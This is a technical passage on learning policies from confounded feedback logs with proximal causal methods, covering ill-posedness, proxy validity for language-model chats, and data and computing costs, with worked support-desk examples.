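Later work has extended the cautious rule to other one-step problems. In *Quantile-Optimal Policy Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues use either an instrument or a pair of proxies to maximise a chosen quantile of the reward, such as the median. A developer might prefer this to maximising the average if a few delighted users could raise the average enough to hide many mediocre experiences. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks roughly like 1/√n if the log covers the best policy, and offer a penalised version that is easier to compute.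 *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also chooses the policy with the best worst case over a set of plausible bridges.

### Continuous actions and longer conversations

Li and colleagues handle actions that vary continuously, such as how much detail to give, in a process with no fixed end. They rely on the separate outcome-side proxy W_t mentioned earlier, with the previous observation and action as the action-side proxy. Their bridge Q solves

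E[Q(O_t, W_t, A_t) | I_t] = E[R_t + γV(O_{t+1}, W_{t+1}) | I_t],

where I_t stands for the current and previous observations and actions, V averages Q over the target policy's actions, and γ is again the discount on later rewards.

Li and colleagues estimate Q for the current policy, differentiate the estimated value, update the policy and estimate Q again. Re-estimating Q at every update takes a lot of computing time and memory. They suggest identifying the gradient directly, as Hong and colleagues do, but say this remains a challenge for continuous actions.

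They compared policies in a simulation with one hidden and one observed state variable. The table gives the average values of learned neural-network policies of the same type.

| Method | 25 trajectories of 25 steps | 100 trajectories of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal method | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| Same method, treating O and W as the full state | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Same method, treating O as the full state | 0.55 | −0.18 |
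| Conservative Q-learning with O and W | 1.41 | 1.29 |

More data didn't help any of the three methods that ignored confounding. Conservative Q-learning, a standard method, lowers its estimates for actions the log rarely contains, but this doesn't correct a biased estimate. The harm also depended on the form of the policy. With a linear policy, the version that used only O improved slightly, from 0.86 to 1.04, but stayed well below the proximal method's 1.71.

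Li and colleagues also applied the method to data from 809 German couples surveyed 14 times. The action was how often partners shared their feelings, and the reward was their satisfaction with the relationship. The learned policy recommended less sharing for couples with frequent conflict and little commitment.

This application gives little evidence about whether the method removed confounding in practice, because the researchers evaluated the policies on held-out couples with their own estimator, which relies on the same assumptions. One assumption is that the division of housework, one of their outcome-side proxies, is unrelated to how much partners share with each other once the observed and hidden states are fixed. That is doubtful, since talking more may change how couples divide the work.

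### Learning a model first

Another group of methods learns a model of the process and then tests policies in simulation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxies to recover the expected reward that a planner needs at each step. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate one set of bridges for rewards and another for the next observation. Their estimator has two stages, and using the same records for both can bias the result, so they split the log into several parts and use all but one for the first stage and the remaining part for the second. They then rotate the parts so that every record is used in the second stage.

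*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Hong and colleagues' work as the move from evaluating policies to learning them. It also points to a newer approach that uses past human or AI actions as clues to the hidden state. If the behaviour policy saw that state, its actions depend partly on it, so a log of an expert agent's earlier replies may contain information about the user that the messages don't.

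## How does ill-posedness limit what can be learned?

The error bound for the policy gradient contained a factor τ, which measures how much solving the bridge equations magnifies small errors in them. These errors are unavoidable because the analyst estimates every average in the equations from a finite log. A problem is ill-posed when tiny errors in the equations can produce large errors in the solution. As a result, when the proxies are weak, an analyst may learn almost nothing about the bridge function from a log of ordinary size, even if every assumption of the method holds.

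### The largest magnification

Suppose a candidate bridge function is wrong by b(W, A). The analyst can't see this error directly. What shows up in the log is its average among records with the same action-side proxy and answer, E[b(W, A) | Z, A], because that is the amount by which the bridge equation fails. Hong and colleagues define τ as the largest possible ratio between the two:

τ = max over b of ‖b(W, A)‖ / ‖E[b(W, A) | Z, A]‖.

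The double bars stand for the root mean square over the log. For conversations, the averages also condition on the history, and τ is the largest ratio at any step. τ is never below 1, because averaging can't increase a root mean square. If τ is 10, a bridge that satisfies the equations to within 0.01 may be off by 0.1.

The magnification comes from the singular values of the conditional expectation operator. For each answer, a function of W can be split into patterns v₁, v₂, …. Averaging turns each v_j into a separate pattern in Z, scaled by a singular value σ_j, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The first singular value is always 1 and belongs to the constant function, which averaging leaves unchanged. Solving the equation divides each pattern in the observed averages by its σ_j, so an error e in pattern j becomes e/σ_j in the bridge. If the bridge can be any function of W, τ is one divided by the smallest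 singular value.

In the support-desk example, W and Z are binary, so there are two singular values for each answer. The second is the correlation between W and Z among users who received that answer. When each proxy matches the user's intent 80% of the time, this correlation is 0.265 and τ is 3.8.

### Proxies that are right 55% of the time

Now suppose each proxy matches intent only 55% of the time. The independence assumptions still hold, and there is still exactly one bridge. For long answers it solves

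0.55 h(0) + 0.45 h(1) = 0.90,
0.45 h(0) + 0.55 h(1) = 0.40,

which gives h(0) = 3.15 and h(1) = −1.85. The satisfaction rates of the two groups differ by 0.50, as before. But the groups now differ by only 10 percentage points in how often W = 1, so the bridge has to differ by 5 between the two values of W.

The analyst, who can't see intent, has to recover these values from the following rows.

| Answer | Z | Users with W = 1 | Satisfied users |
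|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 52.7% | 51.7% |
| Long | 1 | 53.3% | 48.5% |

The two equations are almost the same. Their determinant, which here is the difference between the two shares of W = 1, has fallen about 41-fold, from 0.265 to 0.0064. In this example the determinant equals the smaller singular value, so τ has risen from 3.8 to 156. If the satisfaction rate in the second row were one point too high, the solution would be 2.33 and −1.11 instead of 3.15 and −1.85.

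### The value suffers less than the bridge

A developer uses the bridge only to estimate a policy's value, and the same one-point mistake changes that estimate much less than it changes the bridge. The estimated value of long answers falls from 0.65 to 0.61.

The next table compares the two more generally. It assumes that each of the desk's four satisfaction rates (two for long answers and two for short ones) has an independent error with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

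| Resulting standard deviation, in points | Proxies right 80% of the time | Proxies right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge for long answers at W = 0 | 3.5 | 117 |
| Value of a policy that sends half long answers | 0.7 | 4.7 |

The error in the bridge grows 34-fold, but the error in the value grows less than sevenfold. The log gives a quite accurate estimate of the bridge's average among people who received long answers, since that average must equal their satisfaction rate. The value of long answers is the bridge's average over all users. With weak proxies, W has nearly the same distribution in both groups, with W = 1 for 53% of the recipients and 50% of all users. An error of 1 in the difference between h(0) and h(1) therefore changes the value by only 0.03.

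The table understates how much weak proxies increase the standard error, because it holds the errors in the equations fixed at one point. In a real log, those errors depend on how much R − h(W, A) varies, and a bridge that jumps between 3.15 and −1.85 varies far more than a yes-or-no rating. With this included, the standard error of the estimated effect of long answers is about 1.9/√n with the better proxies and about 48/√n with the weaker ones. To bring it down to 0.05, half the true effect, the desk needs about 1,400 records with the better proxies and about 900,000 with the weaker ones.

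### Slow learning and no learning

If the proxies matched intent exactly half the time, the two rows of the table would be identical, the smaller singular value would be zero and τ would be infinite. Completeness would fail, so infinitely many bridges would fit and more records would not help. At 55%, the solution is unique and the analyst can find it with enough records.

With continuous proxies, τ can be infinite even when the solution is unique. Suppose that, among users who received a given answer, W and Z are normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5. The singular values are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Averaging halves a straight-line pattern in W, reduces a quadratic curve to a quarter of its size and a tenth-degree curve to about a thousandth. The bridge is unique because no singular value is zero, but the values get arbitrarily close to zero, so τ is infinite if the bridge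 can be any function.

Analysts therefore restrict the bridge to J patterns and calculate τ for those alone. In a generic instrumental-variable problem, this restricted τ grows without limit as J increases (Chen and Qi, 2022, *On Well-posedness and Minimax Optimal Rates of Nonparametric Q-function Estimation*).

Hong and colleagues' simulations used Gaussian kernels, which can approximate any function of a continuous observation, including very wiggly ones. Limiting the size of these functions doesn't keep τ finite, because doubling a function doubles both the numerator and the denominator of τ. If averaging shrinks increasingly wiggly functions towards zero, as it usually does with noisy continuous proxies, τ is infinite and the error bound for the policy gradient guarantees nothing. Their method still worked in the simulations, perhaps because its penalties favour smooth functions and because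 values are easier to learn than bridges.

How quickly the error shrinks depends on how fast the singular values fall. If the analyst estimates the first J patterns and ignores the rest, the mean squared error of the bridge is roughly

Σ_{j≤J} 1/(n σ_j²) + J^{−2s}.

The first term is noise, which grows with J. The second is the error from leaving out the bridge's later patterns, which is smaller for a smoother bridge (larger s). Choosing J to balance the two gives the rates below, and no estimator can improve on them for every bridge of the same smoothness. The last column uses s = 2 and, for mild ill-posedness, a = 2.

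| | Singular values | Size of the error | Records needed to halve the error, starting from a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | All about 1 | n^{−s/(2s+1)} | 6 times as many |
| Mildly ill-posed | j^{−a} | n^{−s/(2s+2a+1)} | 23 times as many |
| Severely ill-posed | e^{−cj} | (log n)^{−s} | 300 times as many |

In the severe case, halving the error again would take another 3,000-fold increase. The example with normally distributed scores belongs in this row.

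### What regularisation buys

Regularisation adds a penalty on large or rapidly changing solutions. With a squared penalty of weight λ, the analyst multiplies each pattern by σ/(σ² + λ) instead of dividing it by its singular value σ. This keeps a share σ²/(σ² + λ) of the pattern's true size and prevents tiny singular values from causing huge errors.

The penalty introduces bias, which at the support desk pulls the estimate toward the confounded answer. Suppose the penalty applies to how much the bridge varies around its average, with λ = 0.01. When the proxies are right 80% of the time, the estimated bridge keeps 88% of the variation, and the estimated effect of long answers is +0.06 instead of +0.10. When they are right 55% of the time, the estimated bridge keeps only 0.4% of the variation. It is then almost constant at the naive averages, 0.50 for long answers and 0.70 for short ones, so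 long answers again look 0.20 worse. This estimate would be very stable from one sample to the next, which an analyst might mistake for accuracy.

In theory, the bias disappears if λ shrinks as the log grows. How fast the estimate improves depends on a source condition, which assumes that the bridge consists mainly of patterns that averaging preserves. A common version requires the sum of (h_j/σ_j^β)² to be finite, where h_j is the bridge's component in pattern j. With a suitable λ and β between 0 and 2, the error then shrinks like n^{−β/(2β+2)}, which is n^{−1/3} at β = 2, even for a severely ill-posed problem.

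Weak proxies make this assumption less believable. The bridge must amplify the slight differences that the outcome-side proxy picks up, so much of it lies in patterns with small singular values. For the desk's second pattern, h_j/σ_j is 1.5 with the better proxies and nearly 390 with the weaker ones. Both are finite, so the condition formally holds, but the weaker proxies make the constant in the error bound so large that the rate is of little use.

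### Good averages of poorly known functions

*Inference on Strongly Identified Functionals of Weakly Identified Functions* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2022) shows when an average is easy to estimate even though the function being averaged is not. The value of a policy can be written as Σ_j γ_j h_j, where h_j is the function's component along pattern j and γ_j is the weight on that component. An error e_j in the equations changes the value by γ_j e_j/σ_j, where σ_j is the singular value for pattern j, so a small σ_j does little harm if γ_j is smaller still.

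They distinguish three conditions, each stricter than the one before.

| Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|
| γ_j = 0 wherever σ_j = 0 | Every solution of the equation gives the same value |
| The sum of γ_j²/σ_j² is also finite | An error that shrinks like 1/√n is possible but not guaranteed |
| The sum of γ_j²/σ_j⁴ is also finite | The error shrinks like 1/√n and confidence intervals are valid, however ill-posed the equation |

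The last row also requires that the analyst's function classes are not too complex. The estimator in that row combines the bridge with a second function q(Z), as in the doubly robust formula. Its bias is at most the product of two errors, both measured after averaging over W given Z. If each error is 0.05, the bias is at most 0.0025, and this bound doesn't depend on τ. The estimator also penalises the bridge so that the estimated bridge settles on one solution when there are many. Without the penalty, it could drift among them as the log grows.

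Suppose a developer randomly varies how strongly a system prompt asks for detail and uses that strength as an instrument for answer length. Suppose also that strength and length are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and that intent adds to the rating separately from length. Each singular value is again half the previous one, so estimating the function that relates length to satisfaction is a severely ill-posed problem.

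A policy that makes answers half a standard deviation longer on average, with the same spread, has weights γ_j = 0.5^j/√(j!), where j = 0 is the constant pattern. The factorial makes these weights shrink so quickly that both sums are finite, and an error in the equations changes the value by at most 1.65 times the error's size. For the policy gradient, the factor is 2, because the derivative of the value with respect to average length at the logged policy depends only on the straight-line pattern.

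A policy that keeps the average length but makes answers much more uniform is harder to evaluate. At each strength of the prompt, answer length still has 75% of its overall variance. If the new policy's answer lengths have less variance than that, the second condition fails and the error can't shrink like 1/√n. The developer can therefore learn the value of shifting answers in the direction the instrument moved them, but not the value of making every answer exactly 300 words long.

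The cautious methods described earlier also do not need to find the one correct function. In the value-function version of Fu and colleagues' method, only the value of the best policy has to be identifiable from the log, and the shortfall shrinks at a rate of log(NT)/√(NT) for N trajectories of T steps.

### When one decision follows another

The analyst estimates each bridge from the one after it, so one might expect the error to be multiplied by τ at each step of a conversation. If so, ten steps with τ = 3.8 would multiply the error by about 600,000.

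Fortunately the errors add up instead, as Zhang and Jiang prove for future-dependent value functions in logs without confounding. The error in a policy's value equals the sum, over the steps, of the average amount by which each one-step equation is off at the hidden states the policy visits. This amount is measured against the estimated function for the next step, so the intermediate terms cancel in the sum. In Hong and colleagues' bound for the gradient, τ likewise appears only to the first power, although the length of the conversation enters in other ways.

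Long sequences don't cause ill-posedness by themselves. Chen and Qi study a Markov decision process in which the log records the whole state, so there is no confounding. The value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and then following the target policy satisfies

Q(S, A) = E[R + γ Q̄(S′) | S, A],

where S′ is the next state, Q̄ averages Q over the target policy's actions, and γ is now the discount on later rewards. This resembles an instrumental-variable problem in which the current state and action are the instrument. But the unknown Q(S, A) depends only on the variables that the equation conditions on, so averaging can't hide it. If the equation fails by at most ε everywhere and the largest error in Q is Δ, then

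Δ ≤ ε + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the error is at most ten times the failure. Chen and Qi prove a similar result for root-mean-square errors, with an additional factor that depends on how evenly the log covers the states and actions. They also show that estimating Q is, in the worst case, no harder than ordinary regression. Treating each transcript as a fully recorded state would make coverage very poor, because almost every transcript is rare.

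Chen and Qi prove an upper bound, which guarantees that their estimator's error shrinks at least as fast as a certain rate, and a lower bound, which shows that no estimator can achieve a faster rate in the worst case. Hong and colleagues prove only an upper bound, so their result doesn't show that the error must grow in proportion to τ. At the support desk, τ rises 41-fold when the proxies weaken, but the standard error of the effect rises 25-fold.

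Policies with long memories are hard to evaluate for a different reason, and Zhang and Jiang (2025) prove a lower bound in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*. No method that queries the target policy only on the histories in the log can evaluate every history-dependent policy with a number of records polynomial in the sequence length and the paper's measures of coverage. With two actions per step, there are about a million possible action sequences after 20 steps. A modest log contains few of them, and the method has no information about what the policy would do after the others.

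The result holds even when there is no confounding and each observation gives a lot of information about the state. Hong and colleagues' polynomial bound is consistent with it because their coverage constant can grow exponentially.

Fitting a model of the process and running the target policy inside it can avoid the problem, because the simulation generates new histories on which to run the policy. Zhang and Jiang prove that this works if each observation is informative about the current state, or if the behaviour policy ignored the history. When neither is true, it is not known whether an efficient method exists, and they conjecture that none does. An analyst can use several future observations to reveal the state, but Uehara and colleagues note that the number of possible futures can grow exponentially with the number of observations included. With ten possible observations per step, three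 steps give 1,000 futures.

### Estimating the singular values from a log

With discrete proxies, an analyst can estimate the singular values directly. For each answer, they make a table whose entry for each pair of proxy values (w, z) is P(w, z)/√(P(w)P(z)). Standard software then computes the table's singular values, which for the support desk are 1 and 0.265 or 1 and 0.0064.

Dividing by √(P(w)P(z)) matters when there are many possible values. Zhang and Jiang show that the smallest singular value of an unweighted table can shrink exponentially with the number of remaining steps, even when the future reveals the state perfectly. Suppose each of two intents leads to 500,000 equally likely continuations of a conversation, and they share none. The continuation identifies the intent, but the unweighted table of continuation probabilities has a smallest singular value of only 0.0014. Weighting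 the continuations by how common they are raises it to 1.

Sampling error makes weak proxies look stronger than they are, because a singular value can't be negative and noise tends to push a small one upwards. At the desk, the true singular value is 0.0064. With 10,000 records, half of them long answers, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.014 and would average about 0.012, almost twice the true value. In about a third of samples, the two rows of the table would change order, which reverses the slope of the estimated bridge. The problem is worse in larger tables. With 5,000 records, two unrelated proxies with 50 levels each would produce a singular value of about 0.2 by chance. One check is to shuffle Z among users who received the same answer, recompute the singular values and see whether those from the original data are clearly larger.

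With text, the analyst must first extract features. One approach is to train a neural network to find features of W that Z predicts well, which amounts to learning the patterns with the largest singular values. This reduces noise and works well if the bridge depends mainly on those patterns. It can fail if the most predictable features have little to do with satisfaction. For example, a user's favourite topics may be easy to predict from earlier conversations, while their patience, which affects both the agent's replies and the ratings, is hard to predict. Features chosen without regard to the ratings would then omit the part of the bridge that corrects the confounding.

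Even if the singular values were known exactly, they would describe only how the two proxies relate to each other. If people on phones write shorter messages and open fewer help pages, two proxies based on these habits will be correlated whether or not either reflects intent. The singular values would then show no sign of ill-posedness, but the bridge would adjust for the user's device instead of intent.

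## Do the assumptions of the proximal method hold for conversations with a language model?

Two proxies can be strongly correlated and still violate the method's assumptions, so a developer has to check those assumptions against how the log was generated. In a conversation, the symbols in the policy-gradient theorem would stand for the following.

| Symbol | Role in the theorem | In a chat |
|---|---|---|
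| S_t | Hidden state that drives the reward and the next state | The user's intent and mood |
| O_t | Noisy sign of the state, used as the outcome-side proxy | The user's message |
| A_t | One of a finite set of actions | The model's reply |
| R_t | Reward | A rating |
| O₀ | Earlier observation, used as the action-side proxy | A record from before the chat, such as an old support ticket |

Meta's log of chats with AI characters has most of these. Nie and colleagues give their reward models the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far, and they record reactions such as a thumbs-up. The user's message is the richest sign of what the user wants, but it can't serve as the outcome-side proxy because the model reads it before responding.

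### The model reads the message

The theorem requires the message and the logged reply to be unrelated among users with the same hidden state and history. Hong and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that the behaviour policy observes the state but not the message. A language model does not observe the user's state and bases its reply on the wording of the message, so two users who want the same thing but phrase it differently may get different replies.

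The proof breaks at a specific step. The bridge equation determines the average of the value bridge b_t among users who received reply a, but the value of a policy depends on the average among all users in that state. The proof treats the two as equal:

E[b_t(a, O_t, H_{t−1}) | S_t, H_{t−1}, A_t = a] = E[b_t(a, O_t, H_{t−1}) | S_t, H_{t−1}].

If the model chose *a* because of the message, the users who received *a* had sent different messages from the other users, so the two averages differ.

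In an earlier example with this fault, the agent knew nothing about intent beyond the proxy W, and the estimated effect of long answers was +0.60 instead of +0.10. The same numbers apply if a language model replaces the agent and W is whether the user's message is long. For long answers, the bridge equation gives h = 1.47 for brief messages and h = 0.33 for long ones. The table shows where the error arises.

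| | Long messages, all users | Long messages, among those who got long answers | Average h, all users | Average h, among those who got long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want a quick answer | 20% | 50% | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| Want depth | 80% | 94% | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The last column matches the true satisfaction rates, but the estimate depends on the column before it, which is too high for both groups. The estimated value of long answers is therefore 0.90 instead of 0.65.

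If the analyst defines the hidden state to include the user's message, the independence condition holds automatically, because the state determines the message. But completeness then requires O₀ to distinguish between all the messages a user might send, and a ticket from last month doesn't predict today's wording that well. This definition is hard to avoid in a real chat, because under the theorem the reward can depend only on the state and the action, and the quality of a reply depends on what the user asked.

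### The next message comes too late

The user's next message fails as a proxy because the model's reply influences it. It looks like a safer proxy because the model had not read it when choosing that reply.

Suppose users of the original support desk, where a human agent sensed their intent, write "thanks" after 90% of satisfactory answers and 10% of the others. Let W be 1 if they write it and 0 otherwise. The function h(W) = (W − 0.1)/0.8 then averages to the satisfaction rate in every group of users, so it solves the bridge equation for both long and short answers. Its average over the whole log is 0.60, the overall satisfaction rate. The analyst would conclude that both lengths satisfy 60% of users and that length has no effect. They would find no effect whatever the true effect was, because the proxy W is a noisy measure of the outcome itself.

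Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, prove a related result for proxies that an analyst infers from text. If both proxies come from text that contains information from after the treatment, at least one of the independence conditions fails. They recommend discarding all such text.

### Habits that outlast a conversation

O₀ doesn't have this timing problem, but it must be independent of the rating, conditional on the current state, the reply and the history. People's rating habits make this condition hard to meet.

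Suppose that, in the support desk example with valid proxies, users whose previous question was detailed also rate more generously. Whatever their intent and whatever answer they get, their satisfaction is 5 percentage points higher than before, and everyone else's is 5 points lower. The true effect of long answers is still +0.10, but the bridge equation now gives a value of 0.60 for both long and short answers, so the 10-point difference in generosity reduces the estimated effect to zero. If users whose previous question was simple were the generous raters instead, the estimate would be +0.20.

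Past ratings are therefore a poor choice for O₀. The topic of an old ticket is better, though topic and generosity may also be correlated. The analyst could count generosity as part of the hidden state, but the proxies would then have to distinguish more states.

O₀ must also be unrelated to the current message except through the state and history. This assumption fails when a user writes "as you told me last week" or is wordy in every message regardless of what they want. In a synthetic test by Chen and colleagues, where the true effect was 1.30, inferring the two proxies from separate texts gave estimates of 1.30 and 1.34, depending on whether they used one model or two. Inferring both from the same text gave 1.43 and 1.41. They suggest that two social-media posts by the same person might count as separate texts. This seems optimistic for chats, because a person's writing habits appear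 in both texts.

### What an old record cannot tell

Each proxy needs at least as many levels as there are hidden states, and the number of states grows quickly as hidden traits are added. Three kinds of intent, two moods and two levels of generosity make twelve states. If a company sorts old tickets into ten topics and uses the topic as a proxy, the proxy has too few levels to distinguish them.

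*On Proximal Causal Learning with Many Hidden Confounders* (2020) gives more reason for optimism on this point. It generalises the original result by Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, which required each proxy to have exactly as many levels as the hidden variable. The paper is aimed at industry settings, where detailed user records offer many potential proxies.

Adding levels to a proxy doesn't help if the proxy contains little information about the confounder. A ticket from last month may reflect a user's lasting preference for detail, but it is almost useless for inferring whether the user is in a bad mood today. If an agent heard that mood on the phone and shortened the answer because of it, sorting old tickets into finer categories would not remove the confounding.

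New users have no old ticket. An analyst who drops them learns only about returning users, who probably liked the service more than those who left. Even for returning users, the proxy weakens as the conversation gets longer.

### Replies as actions

The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, and the log must cover all of them. Its error bound is proportional to the coverage constant C, which is at least the number of actions. For a single decision, C is the root mean square of 1/π_b(A | S), where π_b(A | S) is the behaviour policy's probability of the logged action. The mean of 1/π_b(A | S) equals the number of actions, because each action contributes its probability times the inverse of that probability, which is 1, and a root mean square is never below the mean.

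If a reply had only 20 words and each word came from a list of 1,000, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible replies. Keeping the bound the same would take about 10¹²⁰ times as many records as with a single action. In practice C may be infinite, because developers often stop a model from sampling very unlikely words, which gives many replies a probability of exactly zero.

The remedy is to group replies into a few types, such as a short answer, a long answer, a clarifying question and a referral to a human. C could then be as low as 4. Li and colleagues' method accepts continuous actions, so it is an alternative for replies that differ along a scale, such as level of detail.

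If the developer groups answers into coarse actions, such as long and short, the estimated reward of a long answer applies to the mix of long answers in the log. It may not apply to a language model's long answers if human agents wrote the logged ones. Grouping can also hide confounding, since an agent may take more care over long answers for users who seem to want them. The estimate then describes giving careful long answers to those users and careless ones to the rest, a pattern the new system cannot reproduce.

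### Twice the turns, 512 times the records

The bound on the gradient's error grows like T^{4.5} with the number of turns T, so, as noted earlier, doubling the turns calls for 512 times as many records. A factor of T² comes from the size of the bridge functions. If each turn can earn a reward of at most 1, the rewards from turn t onwards total at most T − t + 1. A change in the policy at turn t affects all of them, so the gradient can be as large as a multiple of

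T + (T − 1) + … + 1 = T(T + 1)/2,

which grows like T².

Many users rate a conversation only once, at the end. The total reward is then at most 1 however long the chat lasts, so the bridge grows like T instead of T², and the number of records needed grows like T⁷ instead of T⁹.

| Turns | Records needed, rating at every turn | Records needed, one rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 512 | 128 |
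| 20 | 262,144 | 16,384 |

The table counts records as multiples of the number needed for five turns. These figures come from an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may be smaller. In the two-state simulation by Hong and colleagues, going from one decision to two slightly more than doubled the relative error at 8,000 records. If the error shrinks like 1/√N for N records, bringing it back to the one-decision level would take about 4.5 times as many records.

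One small simulation offers little reassurance, however, because the table holds coverage, the number of policy parameters and the complexity of the bridge functions fixed, and all three tend to get worse as conversations lengthen. Hong and colleagues suggest mapping the history to a shorter summary that keeps the relevant information. For a chat, that summary might be the topic, the number of failed attempts and whether the user has complained, but any detail it drops may have influenced the replies.

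### Billions of parameters

Training for 100 rounds with a billion policy parameters and a million five-turn conversations would take 5 × 10²⁹ operations, according to the formula for the published algorithm's computing time. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 160 million years.

The program can avoid most of this computation by inverting its large matrices once and obtaining the gradient by automatic differentiation, as described earlier. The inversions then take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 14 hours on the same chip. Storage becomes the bottleneck, because each matrix has an entry for every pair of conversations and would fill about four terabytes. Using neural networks or a fixed list of features would avoid these matrices. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* uses a fixed list of features and restricts both the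 bridges and the test functions to linear ones, so the choice of features is decisive.

The statistical bound is proportional to the number of parameters, and no programming trick changes that. A developer would do better to keep the language model's weights fixed and train a small policy, with perhaps a few hundred parameters, to choose the type of reply. The language model can then write a reply of that type.

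### Holding the message fixed

The easiest assumption to repair is the one about the message. Instead of using it as a proxy, the analyst can treat it as an observed covariate. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, start from the view that recorded covariates are at best imperfect proxies for whatever really caused the confounding. *ProximalFM* (2026) follows this framework and divides the recorded variables into ordinary covariates X, action-side proxies Z and outcome-side proxies W. With the message and the earlier conversation in X, the conditions become

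R ⟂ Z | U, A, X
W ⟂ (A, Z) | U, X.

The model can now respond to the message in any way it likes, because every comparison holds the message fixed.

If X contains everything the model read, holding X fixed already removes the confounding, so the proxies are unnecessary. They are useful only when something outside the log also shaped the reply, such as a memory note, a router or a person. The proxies must then reflect that influence, and W must not have been part of it. For example, a stored preference for detail cannot serve as W if the assistant's memory passed it to the model.

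In the sequential version by Li and colleagues, the previous observation and action serve as Z, so they must not affect the current reward once the analyst fixes the current state and action. But users remember the last reply, and Meta's team found that reactions to a message partly reflected how earlier turns had gone. The condition can hold only if the hidden state includes any annoyance left over from those turns.

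### Proxies from outside the chat

If the analyst treats the message as a covariate, no outcome-side proxy is left, and the chat is unlikely to contain another. A company could create one by asking a random sample of users, before they get an answer, whether they want something quick or something thorough. The timing matters because users who get a good long answer may come to believe they had wanted one from the start. Neither the model nor the agent must see users' replies to the survey.

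Such a survey would be imperfect, since people misread questions and change their minds. Adjusting for the survey response as if it were the true intent would leave some confounding, so the analyst still needs a second proxy from a different source, such as an old ticket. Chen and colleagues mention a method by Pearl that needs only one proxy, provided the analyst knows or can estimate how often that proxy is wrong. The analyst might be able to estimate this error rate from long interviews with a few hundred of the surveyed users.

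In the support-desk example, with proxies that are right 80% of the time, about 1,400 records were enough to bring the standard error down to half the true effect. A real survey would need more because the analyst also has to hold the message fixed, but it need not be enormous.

Tang and Wang (2026), in *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, train neural networks to find proxies automatically by sorting recorded covariates into Z, W and X. On IHDP, a standard benchmark for causal inference, their method's within-sample error in estimated individual effects was 23.8% lower than that of the best existing method they tested. They acknowledge that meeting their training objectives does not verify the proxy conditions, because U is unobserved.

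Another problem is that one of the objectives makes Z as uninformative as possible about the outcome. A valid Z usually predicts the outcome, because both reflect the hidden intent. At the support desk, 73% of users whose previous question was simple are satisfied, compared with 47% of the others. A network that removed this association would remove much of what makes Z useful.

Nobody appears to have published an application of the proximal method to logs of conversations with a language model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, earlier research on preference learning had not dealt with confounding by users' characteristics. The closest work is probably by Chen and colleagues, who use language models to extract proxies from hospital notes.

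Their hidden variable is a diagnosis, such as heart failure, that the structured records omit. They take two notes about each patient written by different staff, such as a nursing note and a report on a heart scan. They then ask a language model whether each note suggests the diagnosis, and use the two answers as Z and W. The notes and diagnoses were real, but the researchers simulated the treatments and outcomes so they would know the true effect.

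Among patients with the same true diagnosis, the two answers should be unrelated, which means an odds ratio of 1. Using two different language models brought the result closer to this. For heart failure, the odds ratio was 1.16 when a different model read each note and 2.07 when one model read both, perhaps because a single model tends to repeat its guesses regardless of the note's content.

The researchers also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the true diagnosis. They estimate the odds ratio between Z and W, given the recorded covariates, and stop unless its confidence interval lies entirely between 1 and an upper limit, which they set at 2. In the main experiments, the two combinations of notes that passed gave estimates with little bias, while the others often gave biased estimates.

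A company could run the same check on its own proxies, but it should choose the limit carefully. The support desk's proxies are valid, yet their odds ratio is 4.5 because both are fairly accurate. The check also can't detect a behaviour policy that uses W, since it measures only how the proxies relate to each other.

That matters because the hospital method assumes that nobody acts on the notes. The researchers explain that a patient's complaint of breathlessness would be a bad choice for W because it may affect which drug the doctor prescribes. A message to a chatbot would be a bad choice for the same reason.

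### Logs that fit better

The method suits decisions by someone, or something, that knew more than the log recorded and chose among a few options.

| Who chose the action | What the log lacks | Possible W | Possible Z | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent on the phone | The caller's tone of voice | A survey taken while on hold, which the agent did not see | Type of previous ticket | Rating habits linked to the type of ticket |
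| Tutor | The pupil's visible confusion | A test before the lesson, which the tutor did not see | Requests for help in an earlier course | Pupils who ask for help may rate lessons more warmly |
| Clinician | How ill the patient looked | A blood test taken before the decision, with results that came later | Severity at an earlier visit | Earlier illness may affect recovery in its own right |
| Router | Past complaints that it used to pick a model | Pages the customer viewed before asking | Number of earlier contacts | Frequent customers may rate differently |

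The proposed proxies are illustrations, and people who know how the work is done would need to justify each one. The medical case has the most research behind it, although the sepsis test described earlier used simulated patients.

Agents, tutors and clinicians all respond to what people say, so the analyst still has to hold the recorded words fixed. Overlap also fails if every agent transfers furious callers to a manager, because the log then contains no evidence about what else might have calmed them.

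Old router logs may be the most promising of the four. A router usually chooses between two or three models and makes one decision per query, so the problems with whole texts and long conversations mostly disappear. The hidden variable is also easier to identify than a mood, because engineers can read the router's code and list the signals it used, even if nobody saved their values. A company can look for proxies of the missing signals in its old logs and save the signals themselves in new ones.

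## What can be learned without a valid instrument or proxy?

Many feedback logs have neither a credible instrument nor two credible proxies. Without them, what a company can learn depends first on whether it knows how its system chose each response. If a language model wrote the responses and the company stored the model's full input, hidden intent causes no confounding. The remaining problem is that a new policy would give different responses from the old one.

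### Reweighting whole responses

Importance weighting deals with this by giving a logged rating more weight if the new policy would produce that response more often. A language model writes a response y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight is a product over tokens:

w(x, y) = π_θ(y | x) / π_b(y | x) = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T,

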